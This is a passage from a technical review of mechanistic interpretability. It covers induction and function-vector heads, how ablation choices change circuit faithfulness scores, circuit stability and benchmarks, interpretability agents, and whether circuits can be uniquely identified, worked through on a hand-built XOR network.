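In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% for both FV score and induction score, and in the rest the two groups overlapped by 5–15%. The scores are still related, since in most models the top FV heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked similarly high for FV.

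Because of this correlation, ablating more of the top induction heads also removes more FV heads, which can make the results of an ablation study misleading. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran a second version in which they skipped the top 2% of FV heads when they ablated induction heads, and vice versa. They mean-ablated between 1% and 20% of all heads and measured accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to choose the heads.

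Without this precaution, ablating induction heads reduced accuracy more than ablating random heads did. With it, ablating induction heads had about the same effect as ablating random heads in models above 1 billion parameters. Ablating FV heads still reduced accuracy substantially, and the gap between the effects of ablating FV heads and induction heads was wider in larger models. In the smallest model, the two effects were about equal.

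The order was reversed on the measure Olsson and colleagues had used, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models above 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more than FV heads, though less clearly as models grew. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from using "in-context learning" for two abilities, learning a task from a few examples and predicting later tokens better than earlier ones. Olsson and colleagues had noted the distinction and chosen the second because it was more general.

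### Do induction heads turn into FV heads?

Some FV heads may also develop from induction heads during training. Yin and Steinhardt examined eight training snapshots of each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and FV heads at around step 16,000. Many of the eventual FV heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their FV scores rose, and no head changed from an FV head to an induction head.

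Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps the model learn the more effective one. Alternatively, these heads may perform both functions, and their induction scores may fall only because they split their attention between the two. Yin and Steinhardt consider this less likely because FV heads with low induction scores matter so much. But some of those heads never had high induction scores, which the first explanation doesn't account for. Removing induction heads during training would be a better test, but the paper leaves this to future work.

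The two scores are also difficult to compare. The induction score misses inexact matches, as it did for the rhyming head in Claude Haiku 3.5, while the FV score measures whether a head's output helps with a task, however the head produces it. A head that matches examples by meaning and copies from them could therefore score low on induction and high on FV. The ablations show that heads specialised in literal copying contribute little to few-shot accuracy in larger models, but do not rule out the "fuzzy" induction that Olsson and colleagues proposed.

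*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tests whether function vectors are the output of "symbolic induction" heads, which continue abstract patterns such as ABA and ABB. In Gemma 2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, adding a function vector to prompts without examples raised accuracy from 1% to 86% on ABA and from 11% to 89% on ABB. If the vector carries what these heads normally supply, the model should no longer need them once the vector is added. With the vector in place, ablating the heads made no difference on ABB but reduced accuracy to 65% on ABA, so the vector fully replaced the heads on ABB but only partly on ABA.

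The FV heads may not be a uniform group either. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) selects heads in three Pythia models by how strongly they respond to the answers in the examples, and finds that some of them work against the correct prediction. Ablating both kinds together can understate how much the helpful heads contribute, because the two effects partly cancel. This may be a smaller problem for Yin and Steinhardt, whose score favours heads that make the right answer more likely.

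A model's dependence on induction heads also varies with how its layers were created. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) trained three models on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. They compared a standard 36-layer model with 3 billion parameters, a grown model that started with few layers and duplicated them, and a looped model that applied one block of layers twice. Ablating the top induction heads harmed few-shot performance and the prediction of later tokens more in the grown and looped models than in the standard one, although FV heads remained important too. In the grown model, most of the strong induction heads descended from heads that already showed induction behavior early in training, and duplication had spread them across the layers.

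*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* gives the most detailed evidence for fuzzy induction. It studies how three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters label sentences with invented words. A prompt might label complaints "bar" and compliments "foo", then end with a new complaint. At each label, about twenty heads in the middle layers store the class of the sentence before it. At the end of the prompt, about ninety later heads attend to the labels whose stored class matches that of the new sentence, and copy them. The paper describes these heads as "in effect, induction heads keyed on a class".

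This has the same structure as the two-head account, with a class of sentence in place of the token A. The paper separately tests what the later heads copy and where they attend. Swapping the two labels throughout the prompt changed the answer mainly through the later heads' values, which carry the copied content. Replacing one example sentence with a sentence of the other class lowered the model's preference for the right label by 2.87 nats, and 2.35 nats of that drop came through the keys, which determine where a head attends. Replacing it with another sentence of the same class changed the preference by only 0.08 nats.

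No single head in this circuit directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer. Qwen3-4B, one of the three models, has 1,152 heads, so a list of the top 2% would contain 23 and omit most of the 90 that do the copying.

The labelling task suits an induction mechanism because the right label is always somewhere in the prompt, whereas copying alone cannot supply an antonym that isn't there. Even in the labelling task, the circuit accounted for only part of the behaviour when the labels were meaningful words. It produced the model's tendency to follow the examples, but the tendency to follow the words' ordinary meanings came from outside the circuit.

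## The same circuit scored by different tests

Wang and colleagues reported that the IOI circuit alone achieves 87% of GPT-2 small's performance. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit the same and varied the test. Some versions of the test gave lower scores and one gave nearly 150%, so the 87% depends on the test as well as the circuit.

### Six choices in an ablation test

Testing a circuit by ablation requires six choices. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found no two that made all six the same way. The table shows the choices used to test two circuits in GPT-2 small, the IOI circuit and the circuit for the greater-than task. In that task, the model should continue "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73.

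| Choice | Main options | IOI study | Greater-than study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, features | Heads | Heads and MLPs |
| Component | Nodes, edges, whole paths | Nodes | Paths |
| Replacement value | Zero, noise, average, value from another prompt | Average | Value from another prompt |
| Token positions | All, or only those the circuit names | Named positions | All |
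| Direction | Destroy a clean signal or restore it | Destroy | Destroy |
| Set | The circuit or everything outside it | Everything outside | Everything outside |

For the IOI circuit, Miller and colleagues changed the component, the replacement value, the treatment of positions and some details of the averaging.

| Change to the original IOI test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Ablate edges instead of heads | Rises to nearly 150% |
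| Use values from another prompt instead of averages | Falls (not significantly with edges) |
| Ignore the token positions that the circuit names | Falls |
| Average over more reference prompts | Rises |
| Score each prompt first, then average the percentages | Rises substantially |

The first change matters because Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it as a set of heads. Ablating the heads outside the circuit leaves intact every connection between the heads inside it, including some that the published circuit doesn't contain, such as those from the previous token heads to the name movers. Ablating edges removes those connections too, and the score rises as a result, so on balance they were lowering the logit difference.

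Miller and colleagues needed only about four reference prompts to reproduce the 87%, and few readers would check that number. They suspect that an average over so few prompts still contains traces of particular wrong names, and that a larger sample removes them.

In the docstring task, a four-layer model without MLPs predicts the next parameter name in the documentation of a Python function. The researchers who found the circuit replaced the outputs of all other heads with values from another prompt. The circuit then gave the right answer on 58% of prompts, compared with 56% for the full model. The score was much lower when individual edges were replaced instead of whole heads, but it rose substantially when Miller and colleagues used averages as the replacement values. Restricting the circuit to its named token positions also reduced the score sharply, which suggests that the heads also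 matter at positions the explanation leaves out. The same restriction had raised the score of the IOI circuit.

The third circuit, in Pythia-2.8B, recalls which of three sports a famous athlete plays. Its accuracy fell to 0% when Miller and colleagues replaced the averages with values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport. Mean-ablating the entire model gives an accuracy of 33%, which is chance. Values from another prompt push accuracy below chance because they promote a particular wrong sport. Both kinds of replacement destroyed performance when applied to the circuit itself. This supports the original study's more modest aim of finding where the model recalls the fact.

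### Different ablations for different questions

These differences are not necessarily errors. A reader commenting on Miller and colleagues' online summary argued that a clear enough question has a correct ablation. The reader recommended zero ablation for finding everything a model needs to produce "Mary" from scratch, including the parts that determine that a name comes next, and mean ablation over similar sentences for finding what selects "Mary" once the context calls for a name. Miller and colleagues agreed and said this was what they had meant by "the ablation determines the task".

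The type of ablation can change whether an edge looks necessary, as in a tiny transformer built with Tracr, a tool that compiles a written program into a network's weights. The program computes the fraction of letters so far that are "x". One edge, from the input to an attention head, carries only the positions of the letters. The edge looks essential under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but unnecessary when its value is replaced with one from another prompt, because the positions are the same on every prompt.

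An earlier comparison of three automatic search methods used the zero-ablation circuit as the reference, although the methods relied on values from other prompts. All three seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for the search and the reference circuit, and had every method test edges, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

The defence works well for the choice between zeros and averages, provided that researchers say which reference prompts they used. The same reader pointed out that averaging over general web text would have much the same effect as zero ablation. The defence works less well for the size of the reference sample, since nobody uses four prompts instead of a hundred in order to ask a different question. The reader also suggested that mean and resample ablation both approximate a better measurement, the circuit's performance averaged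 over many corrupted prompts, but take less computation.

### Averages that hide failures

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 6 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit has a difference of 3 on both. Wang and colleagues divide the circuit's average by the model's, which gives 3/3.5, or 86%. Scoring the prompts separately gives 50% and 300%, which average 175%. Neither overall score shows that the circuit's logit difference is far from the model's on both prompts.

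Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's scores for the middle half of the prompts covered a range of up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. They consider it more natural to average the separate percentages, but a percentage becomes huge when the model barely prefers one name to the other.

Errors can also cancel between components. Suppose three parts of a model add 3, 1 and −1 to the logit difference. The first part alone matches the model's total of 3, and the two still match after that part is removed from both. By Wang and colleagues' criteria, it is a faithful and complete circuit. Adding the second part raises the circuit's total to 4 and makes it unfaithful and incomplete. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, by Arcuschin and a co-author, reports similar cases in which removing components makes some incomplete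 circuits complete. A comment on the post *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* warns that automated pruning of a very large graph can reach almost any target score by ablating important parts whose effects offset each other. The commenter recommends ablating parts stochastically instead of completely.

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) addressed the problem of averaging over prompts more directly, by looking for the prompts on which a circuit does worst. For each of three tasks, they paired each of 1,000 ordinary prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones. For each of the million pairs, they ran the circuit on the ordinary prompt, replaced all activations outside it with those from the corrupted prompt, and measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the circuit's.

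The worst IOI pair had a divergence of 14.64, compared with an average of 5.15. The ordinary prompt was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model strongly favoured "Tiffany", but the circuit's top prediction was "them", and "Tiffany" was not among its top three. In the corrupted prompt, Samuel and Adam went to the garden and Daniel gave a drink, so "them" would be a sensible ending. Parts outside the circuit were apparently determining the answer.

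Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that some of those parts become active only around romantic objects. A kiss or a necklace appears in six of the ten worst pairs, but all four kisses come from a single sentence about Erica and Justin, and the other four pairs involve a basketball. The list of worst cases is weak support by itself, though they report further evidence for the pattern.

The original tests kept the place and the object the same in both prompts, so these pairs could be considered unfair. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argue that the proposed mechanism uses neither. When they repeated the experiment with matched prompts, the average divergence for IOI fell to 0.59, so most of it had come from the mismatch. But the worst pair was still more than 15 standard deviations above the average. On the worst matched prompts, the circuit confidently gave the repeated name or a name from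 the corrupted prompt. The greater-than circuit did much better, and its first choice was a valid year even in its ten worst cases, with or without matching.

### Circuits as statistical hypotheses

A faithfulness score is hard to judge without knowing what a good or bad circuit would get. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) replaced such scores with statistical tests. Each test's null hypothesis describes an ideal circuit, and a circuit fails the test if the data contradict that hypothesis.

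- Equivalence tests whether the circuit preserves the mechanism. The null hypothesis is that the circuit outperforms the full model on between 40% and 60% of inputs.
- Independence tests whether the mechanism is confined to the circuit. The null hypothesis is that, once the circuit is removed, how well the rest of the model does on an input is unrelated to how well the full model does on it.
- Minimality tests each edge. The null hypothesis is that removing the edge changes the circuit's performance more than removing an irrelevant edge would, at least 90% of the time.

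The minimality test needs irrelevant edges. Shi and colleagues assumed that a random path through the model is nearly always irrelevant, so they added one to the circuit, removed one of the new edges, and measured the change. They repeated this 1,000 to 10,000 times per circuit.

| Circuit | Equivalence (share of inputs where the circuit wins) | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits compiled with Tracr | Pass | Pass | Pass |
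| Induction, two-layer model | Fail (3%) | Pass (p = 0.67) | Pass |
| IOI | Fail (24%) | Fail (p = 0.01) | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail (7%) | Fail (p < 0.001) | Fail |
| Docstring | Fail (10%) | Fail (p = 0.01) | Pass in the main text, fail in the appendix |

The greater-than circuit is the most robust on worst-case inputs, but it fails every test here. Shi and colleagues could delete about half of its edges, and about 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit, without making either circuit less faithful. The two studies don't contradict each other, because a circuit with surplus edges can still give the right answers.

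The equivalence test is so strict that a circuit reaching 99% of the model's logit difference on every prompt would fail, because it would never beat the model. The other two tests may be too lenient, because a circuit passes whenever the data are too weak to expose a flaw, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often that happens. None of the tests checks what a circuit's parts do. The induction circuit does best among the circuits found in trained models, but the simple account of how induction heads work recovered only 35% of the loss under causal scrubbing.

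Shi and colleagues also compared the four circuits from trained models with random ones. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than most random circuits that contained 90% of the model's edges, so they are far from arbitrary. Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing the same number of random edges from outside that circuit.

The damage from removing a circuit turned out to be a poor measure of its quality. For the IOI and greater-than tasks, replacing the whole model's activations with values from a corrupted prompt did less damage than replacing only the circuit's activations. This did not happen with zero ablation.

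### How far a circuit moves when the search is repeated

The studies described so far tested known circuits. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated the search for circuits under slightly different conditions. They used edge attribution patching (EAP) and its variants, which estimate each edge's effect from gradients.

Edge effects vary widely across prompts even when they are computed exactly. Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (IOI) prompts, and the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its average. When they estimated the effects with edge attribution patching (EAP), the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

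They then drew 100 new samples with replacement from the same set of prompts, so each sample repeated some prompts and omitted others. They ran the full search on each sample and measured the overlap between the resulting circuits as the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges found in either circuit. They did the same with newly generated prompts and with paraphrases. The averages for IOI were as follows.

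| Model | Resampled prompts | New prompts | Paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

Méloux and colleagues conclude that individual edges depend on the exact sample, while the general mechanism is more stable. However, the columns are hard to compare because the circuits differ in quality. In Llama-3.2-1B, circuits from resampled prompts gave a different answer from the model on 66% of inputs, compared with 15% for circuits from new prompts, and circuits that reproduce the model poorly have little reason to overlap. The results for GPT-2 small are more informative because its circuits from resampled prompts gave a different answer on only 11% of inputs, yet their average overlap was 0.67.

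Changing the search settings changed the circuits even more. On the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one setting produced a circuit of 28 edges and another a circuit of 10. Their error rates, 19% and 20%, were too close to favor either circuit, but the circuits had only three edges in common, an overlap of 0.086.

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely report how much a circuit changes when they resample the prompts. They acknowledge that their overlap measure counts every edge equally, so a stable core of important edges could look unstable if many minor edges change between samples. They also tested only the EAP family of methods, and computed exact effects for only one task in one model.

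### What benchmarks count as success

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) tries to make results comparable by fixing many of these choices. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, provide four models, four tasks and a fixed corrupted prompt for every ordinary one. The benchmark scores search methods instead of single circuits. A method has to supply circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share k of the edges, with 0 for a fully ablated model and 1 for the intact one, the two scores are

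CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

with both integrals running from k = 0 to k = 1. The first, the circuit performance ratio, rewards a method for finding parts that help with the task. The second, the circuit-model distance, penalises any departure from the full model and is best at 0. A circuit that scores 150% improves the first measure and worsens the second. Mueller and colleagues argue that earlier work used the single word "faithfulness" for both goals.

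Neither score shows whether a method has found the right edges, because nobody knows the right edges in an ordinary model. Mueller and colleagues therefore also trained a model to perform IOI through a circuit they specified in advance. They score a method by how reliably it ranks that circuit's edges above the others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

Both approaches rest on assumptions. The fixed prompts define the task, as Mueller and colleagues acknowledge. If the corrupted prompt replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name rather than producing the right name. A planted circuit guarantees one correct answer, but a naturally trained model may not have just one. The compiled circuits passed all of Shi and colleagues' tests, but no circuit from a trained model passed them all, so success on planted circuits may not carry over to naturally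 trained models.

Results from the benchmark nevertheless fit the evidence on variance. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that two approaches did particularly well at finding circuits in a competition based on MIB. One combined several search methods, and the other filtered out components whose effects were unstable.

### Published explanations as an answer key

Researchers also use AI agents to work out what a circuit's parts do, and can grade the agents' answers by comparing them with explanations published by human experts. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) did this for six circuits in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. Their agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 to propose hypotheses about each component, run experiments and revise them. OpenAI's GPT-5 matched the agent's descriptions to the published ones.

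The agent's results looked competitive, but so did those of a simpler system that answered in one pass from a fixed set of experimental results. The grading covered only final answers, so the agent got no credit for testing its ideas on new prompts.

Some disagreements came from the published labels used as the answer key. An earlier study of IOI in Pythia-160M had labelled head 2.6 a previous token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently support this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary passages and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. They also found heads in a published circuit for tracking objects in boxes that did not consistently behave as described. Whether to label a head by a pattern it shows on only some inputs is partly a matter of judgement.

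The agent may also have memorised the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it experimental results, it listed the classes of heads and their members almost correctly, with two wrong entries among the duplicate token heads. Its recall was easy to miss because its analysis never included a statement that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations did not use the published terms. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of recalling the circuit.

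Haklay and colleagues tested whether Claude was relying on memory by mixing the experimental results with scrambled versions of themselves. Accuracy barely changed at moderate noise levels but fell substantially once the scrambled share exceeded 70%, so memory alone can't explain the performance. The stable accuracy at lower noise levels could reflect either memory or an ability to detect the pattern despite the noise.

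Haklay and colleagues propose a way to score a grouping of attention heads without knowing the correct grouping. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They swapped the query-key and output-value weights between every pair of heads in a circuit and used the size of the change in output as the distance between the two heads. A good grouping puts heads that are close by this measure in the same group. On a scale from −1 to 1, the experts' grouping of the IOI heads in GPT-2 small scored 0.21, and random groupings averaged −0.28.

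In three of the five circuits tested, the best automated grouping scored higher than the experts' grouping, though this compares the best of many runs with a single published grouping. Automated groupings that scored well also tended to be similar to the experts' groupings, except on IOI in Pythia-160M, the circuit that contains head 2.6. The measure can show that heads belong together, but not whether anyone has described their function correctly.

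## Tiny networks in which every possible explanation can be listed

A computer can test every possible circuit in a network with a handful of neurons, whereas in GPT-2 small researchers can compare a circuit only with the alternatives already found. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues used tiny networks to investigate whether the field's criteria, applied without shortcuts, identify only one explanation of a behaviour.

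The idea of identifiability comes from statistics. A quantity is identifiable if enough data would determine its value. If two unknowns a and b affect the measurements only through their sum, no amount of data can distinguish a = 1, b = 3 from a = 2, b = 2. An explanation of a network has the same problem if another explanation meets every criterion equally well.

Méloux and colleagues trained small MLPs on Boolean functions, which take inputs of 0 or 1 and return 0 or 1, and searched for explanations in two orders:

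- Where, then what: find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour by itself, then work out what its parts compute. Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit in roughly this way.
- What, then where: write down an algorithm that would produce the behaviour, then look for activations that respond to interventions as the algorithm's variables should. This is the causal abstraction test.

Neither order led to a unique answer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) summarises the result as several circuits with zero error, several interpretations of each circuit, and several algorithms that causally match the same network. A single algorithm could also match the network in more than one place.

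### A network small enough to check by hand

All of this can happen in a network with four hidden units. The one below is built by hand to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs x and y is 1. Its answer is 1 when its score is above 0.5.

| Part | Formula | (0,0) | (1,0) | (0,1) | (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | max(0, x − y) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| h₂ | max(0, y − x) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
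| h₃ | max(0, x + y) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| h₄ | max(0, x + y − 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Score | h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 2h₄ | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Each of the four hidden units can be kept or set to zero, which gives 16 possible circuits, and six of them give the right answer on all four inputs. The two smallest, {h₁, h₂} and {h₃, h₄}, share no units and work differently. The first checks for x without y or y without x, while the second checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. The other four are the three-unit sets {h₁, h₂, h₄}, {h₁, h₃, h₄} and {h₂, h₃, h₄}, and the whole network.

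A single circuit can also have several interpretations. In {h₁, h₂}, the two units are not both active on any of the four inputs, so the last step could be "answer 1 if either is active" or "answer 1 if exactly one is active". We can test which is right with an intervention that runs the circuit on (0,1) but copies in the value of h₁ from (1,0), making both units active. The score is then 2 and the answer is 1, so the first interpretation is right.

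In the second search order, we test the two algorithms on the whole network. Algorithm A is "x without y, or y without x", and algorithm B is "at least one, but not both". A does not match the network under any assignment of whole units to its two variables. Under the obvious assignment, h₁ and h₂, setting h₁ to zero on the input (1,0) should change the answer to 0, but h₃ keeps the score at 1 and the answer stays 1. Other assignments fail because h₃ supports the answer on both (1,0) and (0,1), so it would have to belong to both variables. B matches if "at least one" is stored in h₁, h₂ and h₃ together and "both" is stored in h₄. The first three units add up to 2 whenever at least one input is 1, and h₄ subtracts 2 when both are.

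This result favours B only because each variable had to occupy whole units. If a variable may be a weighted sum of units, A matches as well. Its first variable can be h₁ − h₂ + h₃ − 2h₄ and its second 2h₂. The first equals 2 on (1,0) and 0 on the other inputs, the second equals 2 on (0,1) and 0 on the others, and their sum is the score. Exchanging the roles of h₁ and h₂ gives another location for the same algorithm. This is a small-scale version of the problem that Sutter and colleagues proved for arbitrarily complex translations.

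### Smaller circuits and larger networks

An obvious way to reduce the number of explanations is to accept only minimal circuits. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes four meanings of "minimal". In the strictest, no faithful circuit has fewer parts. In the next, removing any set of parts makes the circuit unfaithful. A locally minimal circuit becomes unfaithful when any single part is removed, and a quasi-minimal circuit has at least one part whose removal makes it unfaithful.

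All six perfect circuits in the hand-built network are quasi-minimal. Only {h₁, h₂} and {h₃, h₄} meet any of the stricter definitions of minimality, and both meet all of them, so even the strictest definition leaves two circuits with no components in common. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that many incompatible circuits also remained in the enumeration study after selection for both faithfulness and minimality.

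*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, presented at ICLR 2026, examines how architecture and training affect the number of equivalent circuits in small MLPs trained on Boolean tasks. Larger hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits. Training methods that push a network to use few connections were only weakly related to uniqueness, although one might expect them to leave room for only one circuit.

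Task complexity was a strong predictor. On simpler tasks, the networks collapsed to a single causal pathway but had more redundant circuits, so the number of circuits does not measure the number of mechanisms. If the hand-built network had a fifth unit that always output zero, it would have 12 perfect circuits instead of 6, but still only two minimal ones. The effect of width is a reason to expect rival circuits in language models too, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports language-model circuits that perform well and share little structure.

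### Two rivals in one trained network

"Which Circuit is it?", a series of posts from 2026, starts with a trained network, rather than one built by hand to be redundant, and examines whether better tests can single out one subcircuit. The network computes XOR with two hidden layers of two neurons each. The researchers listed its subcircuits by which neurons they keep, and found several sets of neurons with perfect accuracy, many of which did not contain one another. Each set also came in versions with different connections, sometimes equal in number. The researchers set these differences aside by taking the version of each set with the most connections, and concentrated on the two best candidates, numbers 34 and 44.

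| Stage | What the researchers changed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output | Added noise, or used inputs far outside the usual range, such as (0, 10) | No clear winner |
| Intervention | Neurons inside the subcircuit, ordinary values | 34 follows the network slightly better |
| Intervention | Neurons inside, extreme values | Most subcircuits pass |
| Intervention | Neurons outside, ordinary values | Both pass |
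| Intervention | Neurons outside, extreme values | All subcircuits fail |
| Counterfactual | The whole subcircuit, swapped between two inputs | Several perfect scores |
| Counterfactual | Everything else, swapped between two inputs | 34 alone scores highest |

The first stage did not rank the two subcircuits consistently. With noise added, subcircuit 44 seemed to follow the network's logits more closely on one of the inputs, but 34 agreed with the network's final answers more often. The researchers then trained a second network with almost no noise in its training data. Its subcircuits differed more from one another, but the ranking depended on the test. Subcircuit 44 did better than 47 with noise but worse on inputs outside the usual range.

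Subcircuit 34 did slightly better than its two rivals when neurons were intervened on. The test with extreme values inside the subcircuit was uninformative, probably because these neurons level off at large inputs, so every subcircuit ends up on the same flat part of the curve. The test with extreme values outside the subcircuit counted against both rivals, because the neurons a subcircuit leaves out are supposed to be irrelevant.

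The last stage in *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* uses Miller and colleagues' four tests for whole circuits. Restoring or corrupting the subcircuit did not separate the candidates, but restoring or corrupting everything else did, and 34 scored highest in both of those tests. The researchers then returned to the connections they had set aside. All the leading versions of 34 scored the same, although some did not contain one another, so the researchers could identify the neurons but not how they are connected.

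In the hand-built network, testing the units outside a circuit would reject both {h₁, h₂} and {h₃, h₄}, just as it rejects either of the interchangeable circuits in Wang and colleagues' toy case. Such a test can rank subcircuits only when one comes closer than the rest to containing everything that matters. Subcircuit 34's top ranking is also based on just four inputs to one network.

### Must an explanation be unique?

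Méloux and colleagues left open whether it is a problem that a network can have several explanations. They suggested that several explanations may work equally well for predicting and controlling the network, but that having more than one is a problem if the aim is to understand it, in which case the field may need stricter criteria.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) defends a version of the first position. It rejects the assumption that a network has one natural decomposition, and proposes judging decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention in different research settings. On this view, finding two circuits for one behaviour need not be a problem, since each may be useful for a different purpose.

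In the hand-built network, this holds only for uses close to the tests. On the four ordinary inputs, {h₁, h₂} and {h₃, h₄} predict equally well, but at x = y = 0.5 the first outputs 0, while the second and the full network output 1. Over all inputs between 0 and 1, the first differs from the full network on 62.5% of the square and the second on 12.5%. Using either circuit to control the network is harder still. Setting h₁ to zero, based on the first circuit, or h₃ to zero, based on the second, would not change the answer on (1,0), because the other circuit keeps the score above 0.5.

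Joshi and colleagues make a similar objection in general terms. Success on a test task supports a stronger conclusion only if it rules out internal explanations that would also pass the test but fail at the real goal. Anyone who wants prediction and control in new situations therefore still has to eliminate some rival explanations. This concern is practical. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examines the consequences of relying on one of several defensible circuits, and found that the rival circuits it studied were not functionally interchangeable.

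The opposing view is that a network runs a particular computation, which an explanation should describe. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a trained network contains an explanation of its own behaviour in its internal structure. They call an explanation explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer, so matching outputs is not enough. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that such a computation may exist but adds that a researcher who wants to recover the true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out.

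Both two-unit circuits fail the standard of matching steps, since they reach a score of 1 where the network reaches 2. The full list of four formulas matches best, but it only restates the network. Any shorter account has to group the units, and the choice between A and B then depends on whether a variable may be a weighted sum. So the network has one definite computation, but the evidence supports a unique summary of it only with an extra assumption about how networks store variables. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede part of this, since they hold that the best explanation also depends on the concepts a reader starts with and on how much precision the purpose requires.

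#### Treating equivalent explanations as one

Some rival explanations differ only in wording. Algorithm B can be described as "at least one, but not both" or, with its two variables named "neither" and "both", as "'neither' is false and 'both' is false". Counting these as separate explanations inflates the total. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose treating two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

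They state this in terms of causal abstraction. An interpretation's implementations are all the settings of a given architecture that it correctly describes under the permitted translations. The distance between two interpretations is the largest distance from any implementation of one to the nearest implementation of the other. Equivalent interpretations have a distance of zero.

Nobody can list every implementation of an algorithm in a large model, so Sun and Toneva sample some to estimate whether two models' interpretations are equivalent. They change components outside one model's circuit to make variants that should have the same interpretation. They check whether the model's activations resemble those of its own variant more than those of the other model. The score is near 1 if neither is consistently closer and 0 if the model's own variant is always closer.

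They tested this on six hand-coded transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and check the result, and two look for duplicates by counting. They used 100 variants of each, and models with the same interpretation scored high. Different sorting methods averaged 0.43 with one another but 0.01 with the counting methods, so the score also reflects how closely two algorithms are related. On IOI, the average was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two. Earlier studies had also found different circuits in the two families.

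For the hand-built network, the principle merges the two wordings of B, since they describe exactly the same networks, but keeps A and B separate. The circuit {h₁, h₂} implements A but not B. Both of its units are zero on (0,0) and on (1,1), so it cannot make the distinction B requires between "neither" and "both".

The example also shows a difficulty with the sampling method, which requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit. A researcher who had found {h₁, h₂} would vary h₃ and h₄ and produce implementations of A, while one who had found {h₃, h₄} would vary h₁ and h₂ and produce implementations of B. Comparing whole families of networks removes the differences in wording, but when the network contains two circuits, the result still depends on which one the researcher found first.

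The result also depends on the level of description. If the interpretation is only that the network computes XOR, then every network that computes XOR implements it, and A and B count as the same. Sun and Toneva prove bounds that link the distance between interpretations to the similarity of activations. Their upper bound loosens as interpretations become more abstract, because networks that share a very general description can have very different activations.

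#### Choosing by simplicity and other virtues

Scientists often have several theories that fit the data, and choose between them on other grounds. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, propose doing the same for circuits. They were responding in part to two published accounts of the same model that contradict each other. They consider three virtues most important for choosing between explanations: simplicity, fruitfulness, and being hard to vary. Fruitfulness is the probability an explanation gives to data that nobody had when it was proposed. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit improves

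log P(data | E) − k(E)

where k measures the explanation's complexity. An arbitrary extra clause raises k without making the data more probable, so this criterion penalises it.

Both two-unit circuits are hard to vary in one respect, since deleting either unit produces errors. Simplicity does not separate them reliably. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list three ways to measure it: counting the entities an explanation mentions, measuring the length of its description, and finding the shortest program that generates it. By the first measure the circuits are tied, with two units each. By the length of the description, the result depends on what one writes down. The weights of {h₁, h₂} are slightly simpler, because {h₃, h₄} needs an offset and a weight of −2. But as a logical formula, A takes five operations and B takes four:

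A = (x AND NOT y) OR (y AND NOT x)

B = (x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y)

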